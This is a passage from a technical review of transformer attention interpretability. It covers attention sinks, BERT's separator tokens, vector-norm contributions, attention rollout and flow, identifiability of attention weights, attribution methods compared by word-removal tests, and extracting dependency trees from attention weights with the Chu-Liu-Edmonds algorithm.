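| Separator | −0.69 |
| Special first token, used for predictions about the whole text | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The special tokens and punctuation marks had remarkably large weights, as earlier studies had reported, but their contributions were generally small.

Words that were rarer in BERT's training data tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, these correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore seems to reduce the contribution of common words mainly by shortening their vectors, which a map of its attention weights mostly doesn't show.

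Kobayashi and colleagues also trained transformers to translate German into English and used attention to work out which German word corresponded to each English one. They compared the results with human alignments, using an error rate that is 0 for a perfect match. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence marker, which received large weights but had short vectors.

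These figures depend on which English word the attention is linked to. Suppose the model has just received "a" and is about to produce "student". In the early layers, attention goes to "ein", the source of "a", and in the later layers it goes to "Schüler", the source of "student". The layer with the largest contributions matched the human alignments well (25.0) when Kobayashi and colleagues linked its attention to the word received, and very badly (83.0) when they linked it to the word about to be produced. So a large contribution shows that a head moved a lot of information from a position, but not which prediction the information was for.

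The norm also ignores direction. The formulas of Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau account for direction, but only in a model with a single attention layer. In a deep transformer, using the norm corrects a mistake about what one head wrote into the residual stream, but it doesn't measure how that output affected the rest of the model.

### BERT's separator token

BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each text, so a passage of two paragraphs contains two separators. Clark and colleagues found that these separators received over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly across a 128-token passage, the two separators would together receive 1/64 of it.

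More than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. Clark and colleagues therefore doubted that the separator collects a summary of the paragraph for other heads to use, because collecting one would require heads to attend broadly over the paragraph when processing the separator.

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. In one head in the eighth layer, for example, the direct object of a verb attends to the verb, while words that aren't nouns, and so can't be direct objects, mostly attend to the separator. They call this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

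To test the idea, they computed how fast BERT's error in predicting hidden words changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small, so slightly more or less of it would have made almost no difference to the output.

The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured help explain this result. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the error *L* with respect to the head's output at position *i*, then the gradient with respect to a single weight, holding the other weights fixed, is:

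$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot f(x_j)$$

When $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, this product tends to be small too. Clark and colleagues proposed the no-op as speculation, which their gradient results supported. The vector lengths are good independent evidence for it.

BERT might work less well if its heads stopped attending to separators. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to one weight while the others stay the same. But the weights in the model must sum to 1, so attention taken from the separator must go to other tokens, whose vectors are longer.

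### Attention sinks in language models

In left-to-right language models, the first token usually receives much attention and contributes little, as the separator does in BERT. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens "attention sinks". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 210 studies of sinks, cites a finding that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. In models that process images, sinks tend to be patches of plain background.

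Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax function, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1. Suppose a head's function is to find a verb, but none of the 1,000 tokens available to it is a verb. If they all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. Now suppose there is also a first token with a score of 10. Its exponential is about 22,026, so it gets 96% of the weight and the other 1,000 tokens share 4%. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too.

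Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on this while trying to run them on endless text with limited memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

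| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Without the first tokens, the model's predictions were useless. Storing just four of them restored its performance. Putting line breaks in their place worked almost as well, so the tokens' content hardly mattered.

In the example above, removing the first token raises the weight of every other token 23-fold, although none of their scores has changed. The head then adds the average of the irrelevant vectors at full strength. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, obtained a similar result by changing the attention weights directly. In the two layers of Mistral-7B tested, moving a head's attention from the sinks and spreading it evenly over the latest 64 tokens did more damage than setting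 the head's output to zero.

Models differ in how much they depend on their first tokens. When Xiao and colleagues dropped these tokens, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to about 3,360, but Falcon-7B's rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

The two kinds of test that researchers use to measure importance therefore give conflicting results for a sink. Its contribution is negligible in size, yet deleting it can ruin the model's predictions. Both results are correct, because the predictions depend on having some token in that role but hardly at all on that token's meaning. Anyone who deletes or masks early text may remove a sink by accident and mistake the damage for a loss of information. Sinks at the first token also inflate the average distance over which a model seems to attend.

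### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token becomes the sink because it is the only token that every position in a left-to-right model can attend to.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines how the first token attracts so much attention. In LLaMA3-8B, its key vector is shorter than those of other tokens, which on its own would lower its attention scores. But the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries at other positions, which raises the scores by more than the short length lowers them. The token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so it contributes little despite the attention it receives.

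Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. By this standard, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. The sink disappeared when the text was a single token repeated. In that case, every position has the same vector as the first, and the attention spreads out among them.

To find the cause of attention sinks, Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters with different designs. In one, they gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sinks moved from the first token to the extra key, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they gave the extra key a long enough value vector, the sinks moved back to the first token.

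In another design, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to below 1%, again without making the model's predictions worse. When they rescaled the new scores to sum to 1, the sinks returned. In models with 1 billion parameters, removing the constraint reduced the share from 45% to about 2%, although the predictions became very slightly worse. They conclude that sinks store excess attention and come at least partly from the constraint on the weights. They left open whether sinks make a model perform better.

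*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the vector at the position it attends from, so it slows the mixing.

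One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the text. Of the tokens plotted, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Clark and colleagues described the same on-off behaviour in BERT.

Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much more when they removed the marker at the beginning of the prompt. This fits their account, but removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways. When they trained their own models with such a marker always in first position and then left it out, the prediction error (the average negative log probability of the correct token) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker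 to a similar degree, some of the extra spread may come from this damage.

Barbero and colleagues' other evidence avoids this problem. If sinks protect against over-mixing, they should be more common in models trained on longer texts, where more tokens get mixed. The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces had many.

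They also expected more sinks in larger models, which have more layers. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues had found a clear increase with size in only one of the five families they examined. Their lower threshold of 0.3 may explain the difference, since nearly all heads in LLaMA3-8B already passed it, leaving little room for an increase.

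The two accounts agree that heads need a way to add nothing and that a sink provides it under softmax. They differ on whether the sink is a by-product of the constraint on the weights or a protection that models need to handle long texts. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims necessity in its title, but only for softmax transformers. Gu and colleagues trained models without the constraint on the weights, and their results show that at least small transformers can do without sinks when heads have another way to produce a small output.

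### Designs that reduce sinks

According to Su and colleagues, researchers at first mostly made use of sinks, and systematic work on removing them began in 2025. One practical reason to remove them is that the extreme values that accompany sinks can destabilize training and make it harder to run models with low-precision numbers. The survey lists three main types of remedy: gates, modified softmax functions and learned attention biases, such as the extra key that Gu and colleagues tried.

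Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which it computes from the vector at the current position:

$$y_i'=y_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_\theta)$$

The matrix $W_\theta$ is learned, σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In a simpler version, each head has a single number that scales its whole output. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever it attends, so it no longer needs a sink.

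Adding gates reduced the average share of each layer's attention that went to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer the share fell from 83% to 4%. The gated models also performed better. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. On a benchmark of long texts, gated models scored over 10 points higher when the texts were longer than those in their training. This suggests that long-text performance doesn't depend on sinks themselves, though heads may still need some way to switch off.

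Other remedies move the sink without removing the need for it. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a special learned token at the start of every text. The model ran stably on long texts with only that token and the most recent ones in memory, while an ordinary model also needed several of the first tokens.

They also tried adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. The change helped somewhat, but the model still used its first tokens as sinks, probably because the added token always has a score of 0. Among 1,000 other tokens with the same score, it would receive only 0.1% of the weight. In Gu and colleagues' design, training can give the extra key a much higher score.

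These designs make attention maps look more informative, but the weights still don't measure contributions. In a gated model, a head might put 0.9 of its weight on a relevant-looking verb while its gate is almost closed. The map would then show a strong link between two words even though the head transferred almost nothing, and the reader would have no reason to suspect this, because the verb doesn't look like a sink. Any measure of contribution in such a model has to include the gate as well as the weight and the value.

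### Reading a map that contains sinks

Many published maps leave out the first token or the separators, which is reasonable for studying the links between words. But rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can make an almost inactive head appear to focus on one word. For example, if a head gives 0.90 of its weight to a sink, 0.06 to "chase" and 0.04 to "dogs", leaving out the sink and rescaling raises "chase" to 0.60. Readers can spot this only if the map also shows how much weight the sink had.

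Oskin reports attention to sinks separately from the remaining attention for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received about 60% of all attention, ranging from over 80% in one early layer to under 40% in some others. He then reports each kind of link as a share of the remaining attention. The previous token, for example, received 8.1% of it, or only about 3% of the total. A reader who mistook the first figure for the second would overestimate that link's share of all attention by a factor of two and a half.

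The 60% depends on Oskin's broad definition of a sink, which covers the beginning-of-text marker, the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any token that takes more than 5% of a passage's attention. Some of these tokens may well carry content that the model used. His figure is therefore not comparable with the 46.7% that Qiu and colleagues measured for the first token alone.

Other definitions leave out too much. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than a set multiple of the average, and they give 1,000 as an example. Each position gives out a total of 1, so the average received is also 1, and no token can receive more than the number of positions in the text. With a multiple of 1,000, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens could not contain a sink, so the separators in BERT's 128-token passages would not qualify.

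A sink by definition contributes little, but neither a fixed list of tokens nor a threshold on the attention weights can establish that a token does so. The norm can, at least for a single head, and it requires only the model's matrices and the vectors from an ordinary run. It also makes much of the sorting unnecessary, because a sink with a short vector shrinks on the map even if no one has identified it as a sink beforehand. The vector to measure is $f(x)$, not the residual stream that enters the head. In an early layer of Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the residual stream at the beginning-of-text marker was 614 times as long as at the median token, so a map weighted by that length would make the sink look even more important than the attention weights do.

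## Does attention to a position identify the word the model used?

The word labels on an attention map are accurate only in the first layer, where the vector at each position represents that word and its place in the text. The first layer's heads then add information from other positions, and later layers mix the resulting vectors further. A large weight on "Bob" in a late layer means that a head drew on the vector at that position, which may by then contain more information from other words than from "Bob".

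In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early left-to-right language model, is given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and predicts "Alice". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) summarises the explanation by Wang and colleagues (2023). Some heads detect that a name occurs twice and write information about the repetition into the vector at the second "Bob". Later heads attend to that position and use this information to stop the model from answering "Bob". An attention map of the later heads would show a strong link to the word "Bob", but the information they read there depends on both occurrences of the name.

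### How much of its own word a position keeps

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how BERT mixes information between positions by testing whether a hidden vector (the vector at a position after some layer) could still be matched to its input word. They used 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden vectors back to the input vectors, then chose the nearest token in the same text. In the last layer, this method identified 93% of tokens correctly. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% correctly in the last two layers, so the way BERT encodes a word's identity changes with depth.

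The map had to choose among only a few dozen tokens. A small trace of a hidden vector's own word may be enough to choose correctly, so the 93% doesn't show that the vector consists mostly of that word.

Brunner and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each input word contributes to a hidden vector. They computed how strongly the vector $e_j$ at position *j* responds to small changes in each input vector $x_i$, and converted the results into shares:

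$$c_{ij}=\frac{\left\|\partial e_j/\partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k\left\|\partial e_j/\partial x_k\right\|}$$

| Point in the model | Median share of a position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| After layer 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| After layer 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, nearly 90% of the typical vector's sensitivity is to other words, but a position's own word usually still has the largest single share. Its typical share of 10.7% is about six times what it would be if 58 tokens contributed equally. Among the other words, the closest neighbours contribute the most. A position's label on an attention map is therefore often the best one-word description of it, but poorly describes its full contents.

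### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention through the layers to the input words. Attention rollout has three steps:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in each layer. This gives one matrix $W_l$ per layer, with a row for each position.
2. Average this matrix equally with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the residual connection that carries each position's existing vector forward.
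3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers.

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The calculation multiplies the weights along each path from a position in the top layer to an input word and adds up the results.

A hypothetical model has two layers with one attention head each. In the first layer, position 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In the second layer, position 3 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 2 and 0.1 to itself. The table shows how much of position 3's final vector each method traces to each word.

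| Input word | Second layer's weights alone | Raw weights multiplied | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Word 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Word 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The second layer's weights suggest that position 3 used word 2. But multiplying the raw weights gives word 1 a share of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because most of the information at position 2 came from word 1. Rollout halves both weights, which reduces word 1's share to 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 and leaves word 3 with the largest share.

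The attention weights are the same in every column, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.18 comes entirely from the assumption that the residual connection supplies half of each new vector. Multiplying the raw weights assumes it supplies nothing, which is clearly wrong, but one half is only a convention. The real proportion depends on the vectors the model adds together. If the residual connection supplied 80% in both layers, word 1's share would be only 0.03. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues treat the equal split as an assumption and instead estimate the proportion from vector lengths in 32 models.

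Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feedforward networks, and it gives every head the same importance. For this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout computes, not for what happens to the model's hidden vectors. Rollout also gives the same scores whichever output one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. It therefore can't show that a word counted in favour of one answer and against another.

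Attention flow uses the same matrices $A_l$ but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input word, an algorithm finds the largest amount that could flow between that word and the chosen position. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so word 1 gets 0.40, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.40. Each word's flow is calculated separately, and the results needn't sum to 1.

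Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these effects with the attention scores at the special token the model predicts from. The table shows average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

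| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods predicted the effect of replacing words far better than raw attention did. But the raw weights of the first layer, before any mixing, did almost as well. The first layer also provides some evidence against the equal split. Adding the residual connection there only moves the special token up the ranking, without reordering the other tokens, yet the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.32.

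The advantage almost disappeared in a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On 100 sentences, Abnar and Zuidema found last-layer correlations with gradients of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

They tested only models in which every position can attend to every other, and warned that both methods would favour early tokens in left-to-right models. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose every later position gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token in every layer. Rollout halves this to 0.3, but the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. After ten layers, rollout assigns 97% of each later position's content to the first token.

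### Different weights with the same output

Even without mixing between layers, an attention weight may not identify the word the model used. Brunner and colleagues also proved that, for long enough texts, a head can produce the same output with different weights. Suppose a head averages three value vectors with one entry each: 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token looks most important in the first case and least important in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

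In general, let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that the head averages, one for each of *n* tokens. If the head's dimension is $d_v$, the rows of *T* span at most $d_v$ dimensions. When *n* is larger than that, some changes Δ to a position's weights have no effect:

$$(a+\Delta)\,T=aT\quad\text{whenever}\quad \Delta T=0$$

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of Δ must sum to 0. This adds one more constraint, so the proof requires $n>d_v+1$. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so the proof applies only to texts of at least 66 tokens. The new weights also can't be negative. The softmax gives every available token a weight above zero, so there are always infinitely many changes small enough to meet this condition. The exception is when one token has all the weight, in which case there may be no alternative weights.

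These alternative weights leave the output exactly the same, unlike the adversarial weights found for recurrent classifiers. But the proof shows only that they exist, and they may be very similar to the original weights. Any change that reduces a weight already close to zero must be very small.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof leaves out how a head produces its weights. The scores are dot products of queries and keys, so if these vectors have 64 entries, the matrix of scores for the whole text has a rank of at most 64. To test whether this limit matters, they trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews. They then took a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set would have required a score matrix of full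 rank, which the head could not produce.

This is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-picked weights, and it shows that Brunner and colleagues' conditions are too weak if the alternatives have to come from a real head. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that a head's weights may still not be unique, since they drew their alternatives at random and could easily have missed rare ones that a head can produce. They suggest making alternatives harder to find by using shorter keys or longer value vectors. Neither change generally reduced accuracy on their ten classification tasks.

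Brunner and colleagues' remedy is effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this removed the separator's peak in the middle layers, which fits the view that attention to the separator is a no-op. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) confirmed on several tasks that separators and punctuation lose much of their weight, but the special first token does not. Kobayashi and colleagues, using vector lengths, had found small contributions from all three.

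Effective attention also has problems. For both sets of weights in the example above, it is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers reproduce the output of 2 but do not sum to 1, and in longer examples some can be negative. The third token also has the largest value, although the head gave it no more weight than the first token in either case. Sun and Marasović argue that effective attention highlights more of the linguistic features relevant to a task, but they base this on patterns in the attention maps and did not test it by removing words.

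### Tracing more than attention weights

Later methods add parts of the model that rollout leaves out. *GlobEnc* (2022) replaces the weights with vector lengths and includes the residual connections and both layer normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors in each layer. It then combines the layers using rollout. The two normalisation steps turned out to counteract each other, so a method that includes only one may be misleading. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) also traces the whole attention block, and reports that its explanations are more faithful than those from gradient-based methods.

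Both approaches reduce each link between positions to a single number, which loses information about direction. *DecompX* (2023) avoids this by carrying a separate vector for each input word through every layer, including the feedforward networks and the final classifier. It can therefore show that a word counted for one class and against another. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) instead sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the vectors at other positions change.

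Gradients are another way to tie the trace to a particular output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes two 2021 methods by Chefer and colleagues, one of which combines each layer's attention weights with their gradients. A weight then counts for little if changing it would barely affect the prediction. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) limits rollout to paths that end at the predicted token and adds value vectors and second derivatives. It reports the best results on five removal tests, all run by its developers.

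In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace a model's answer back to the input words. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a fixed vector for that token. The researchers start with the correct token's fixed vector and convert it, layer by layer, into the direction at each earlier position that would raise the token's score. A word's importance is the dot product of its input vector with the direction at its position. In each head, half of the trace goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys, so a word can matter because it supplied content or because it influenced where the head attended.

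### Which traces predict the effect of removing words?

Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with raw attention and rollout in several current language models. They removed words by setting their input vectors to zero. They scored each method by how much more probability the correct answer kept when only the method's highest-ranked words remained than when those words were removed. They measured this over a range of word counts, and higher scores are better. The table shows the scores for completing factual statements.

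| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 22.3 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 21.6 |
| Raw attention, average | 19.1 | 19.2 | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.7 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −8.3 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.8 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 31.0 |

Rollout did worse than a random order in all four models, while raw attention from the last position did much better. This reverses the result from Abnar and Zuidema's small model. A likely reason is the bias towards early tokens that Abnar and Zuidema predicted, though Jantsch and colleagues don't test it. Rollout has also done badly in models of gene activity. On a removal test in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), it scored close to zero in two of three models, while methods that propagate relevance back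 from the output scored around 1 in the same two.

The fuller trace improves on raw attention more for some tasks than for others. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about a paragraph, average raw attention scored 72.4 and the fuller trace scored 74.8. On film reviews, raw attention scored 11.5 and the fuller trace scored 30.2. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the answer to a question is usually in one place, while sentiment is spread over many words. Attention from the last position seems to be a good guide to where a model looks up an answer, but a much weaker one when the evidence is spread out.

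In another comparison on the film reviews, a trace through content alone, such as the values, scored 27.4. A trace through only the parts that control the flow of information, such as queries and keys, scored 6.5, and an equal mixture of the two scored 38.3. Both kinds of influence matter, and an attention weight doesn't separate them.

Jantsch and colleagues tested their own method and report single runs, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Even in their tests, average raw attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, 31.9 to 26.3, and another tracing method did better on factual statements with Qwen3-4B.

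Rankings of methods also vary between studies. UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, traces credit through values, queries, keys and feedforward networks. They tested it on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, removing words in order of their ranked importance. The score was the difference in the correct token's probability between removing the least important words first and removing the most important first. UNPACK scored 0.085 and a random order scored −0.001. Information Flow Routes, an earlier tracing method by Ferrando and Voita (2024), scored 0.084, but it did worse than a random order in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on factual statements with Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different models and texts, so both results may be right, but a method's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another. Chen and colleagues didn't include raw attention in their comparison.

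Some of the variation may come from the tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that results depend on whether a test masks or replaces a word, so comparisons should use the same procedure. Other tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that these tests keep more of the text for a method with higher average scores, which alone can make the method look more faithful. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the same number of words for every method.

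Even a complete trace describes only what contributed in a single run, which can differ from what the prediction depended on. When Chen and colleagues traced the "Alice and Bob" predictions, components in GPT-2's first layer received a lot of credit. They received about as much on control prompts with no repeated name, so this credit had little to do with the task. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified through interventions appeared much less often in the traces of the control prompts.

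## How is a dependency tree extracted from attention weights?

A dependency tree describes the grammar of a sentence by attaching each word except the root to its syntactic head, the word it depends on. In "She reads old books", "reads" is the root, "She" and "books" attach to it as its subject and object, and "old" attaches to "books". A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links, and they never form a loop.

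An attention head, by contrast, has a weight for every pair of words in both directions. This sentence has 12 such weights, excluding those from a word to itself, but its tree has only three links. To extract a tree from the weights, researchers borrowed a method from parsers (programs that analyse grammar), which score every possible link and search for the tree with the highest total. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, applied this method to models that translate from English into seven languages. They compared the results with a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their correct trees. It contained 1,000 English sentences from news sites and Wikipedia, annotated in the style of Universal Dependencies, a project that uses the same rules for many languages.

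Researchers have to turn the attention weights into one score per possible link before the search can start. Each decision they make in doing so relies on an assumption about how a model would represent grammar.

### From attention weights to link scores

Extracting a tree requires choosing which attention heads to use. Raganato and Tiedemann built a separate tree from each of the 48 heads in a model, which assumes that a single head might hold the whole tree. In *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, Mareček and Rosa (2018) averaged the heads in each layer and combined the layers, using essentially the calculation that Abnar and Zuidema later called attention rollout. This assumes that grammatical patterns remain detectable after being averaged with the heads' other attention patterns.

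In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) combined up to four heads for each type and direction of link, because they had noticed that different heads can capture different cases of the same type. For example, one head in BERT links an adjective to its noun when the two are at most two positions apart, and another does so when they are further apart. Going from one head to four raised the share of correctly attached words from 37.4% to 52.0% without changing BERT. But they chose the heads by checking them against annotated sentences, so the trees depend partly on those annotations as well as on the model.

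The next step is to delete special tokens, such as BERT's separators, which are not part of a dependency tree. A word's remaining weights then don't sum to 1. If 0.9 of the attention from "old" went to a separator, its weights to the other words sum to only 0.1 and have little influence on the tree's total weight. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would increase that influence, even if the head was almost inactive at "old".

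If the model splits words into pieces, the pieces are again usually merged as Clark and colleagues did, by summing the attention they receive and averaging the attention they give. Suppose "books" consists of "book" and "s". If "old" gives the pieces 0.35 and 0.25 of its attention, it gives the word 0.6. If the pieces give "reads" 0.5 and 0.3 of theirs, the word gives "reads" 0.4. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, summed in both cases. "Books" would then give "reads" 0.8, and the weights it gives would add up to 2, so a split word influences the search more than an unsplit one. Raganato and Tiedemann avoided the problem by training their models on whole words.

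The direction of a link is harder to settle. A weight from "books" to "reads" could mean that dependents attend to their syntactic heads, or that syntactic heads attend to their dependents. Clark and colleagues tried both directions for each type of link. In nearly all the cases they report, the best results came from dependents attending to their syntactic heads, probably because a word has only one syntactic head but can have several dependents. Htut and colleagues assumed the opposite when building trees, treating the attending word as the syntactic head of the words it attends to.

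Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, avoided the choice by multiplying each weight by the weight in the opposite direction:

$$s_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ji}$$

In matrix terms, this multiplies the attention matrix by its transpose entry by entry. (An ordinary matrix product would instead measure whether two words attend to the same words.) The score is high only if the attention is mutual, so a link with a weight of 0.9 one way and 0 the other gets a score of 0.

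The product can't work in a left-to-right model because one of the two weights is always zero. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), which studies GPT-2 and the Pythia models, uses the other weight. These weights aren't on the same scale, because later words divide their attention among more candidates. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the tenth token gives each available token 0.1 on average but receives only about 0.002 from each later one. Correcting for this made little difference to the results.

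### The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm

Suppose that, after these steps, one attention head has the following weights, where each row shows how a word distributes its attention.

| | She | reads | old | books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **reads** | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| **old** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **books** | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If dependents attend to their syntactic heads, the goal is to choose one link from each row except the root's, so that the links form a tree and their weights have the largest possible total. This is the maximum spanning tree. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which dates from the 1960s, finds it as follows:

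1. It takes the root as given, in this case "reads", and discards all links that would attach the root to another word.
2. For every other word, it picks the link with the largest weight. "She" picks "reads" (0.70), "old" picks "books" (0.60) and "books" picks "old" (0.50). Had these links formed a tree, it would necessarily be the best one, as *Dependency Parsing as Head Selection* (2016) points out, and the algorithm would stop. But "old" and "books" point at each other, and neither is connected to "reads".
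3. It treats the loop as a single unit and compares the ways of attaching it to the rest of the sentence. If "books" gives up its link to "old" and attaches to "reads", the two words contribute 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00. If "old" attaches to "reads" instead, they contribute 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. Attaching either word to "She" scores lower still.
4. It keeps the best option and repeats the process if another loop appears.

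Including the 0.70 for "She", the total is 1.70 if the loop is broken at "books" and 1.50 if it is broken at "old". The search therefore breaks it at "books", which gives the correct tree even though "books" attends more to "old" than to "reads". It found the link between the verb and its object only because every word had to be connected.

The product that Ravishankar and colleagues use gives the same links. The scores are 0.35 for "She" and "reads", 0.30 for "old" and "books", and 0.17 for "reads" and "books". All other pairs score close to zero.

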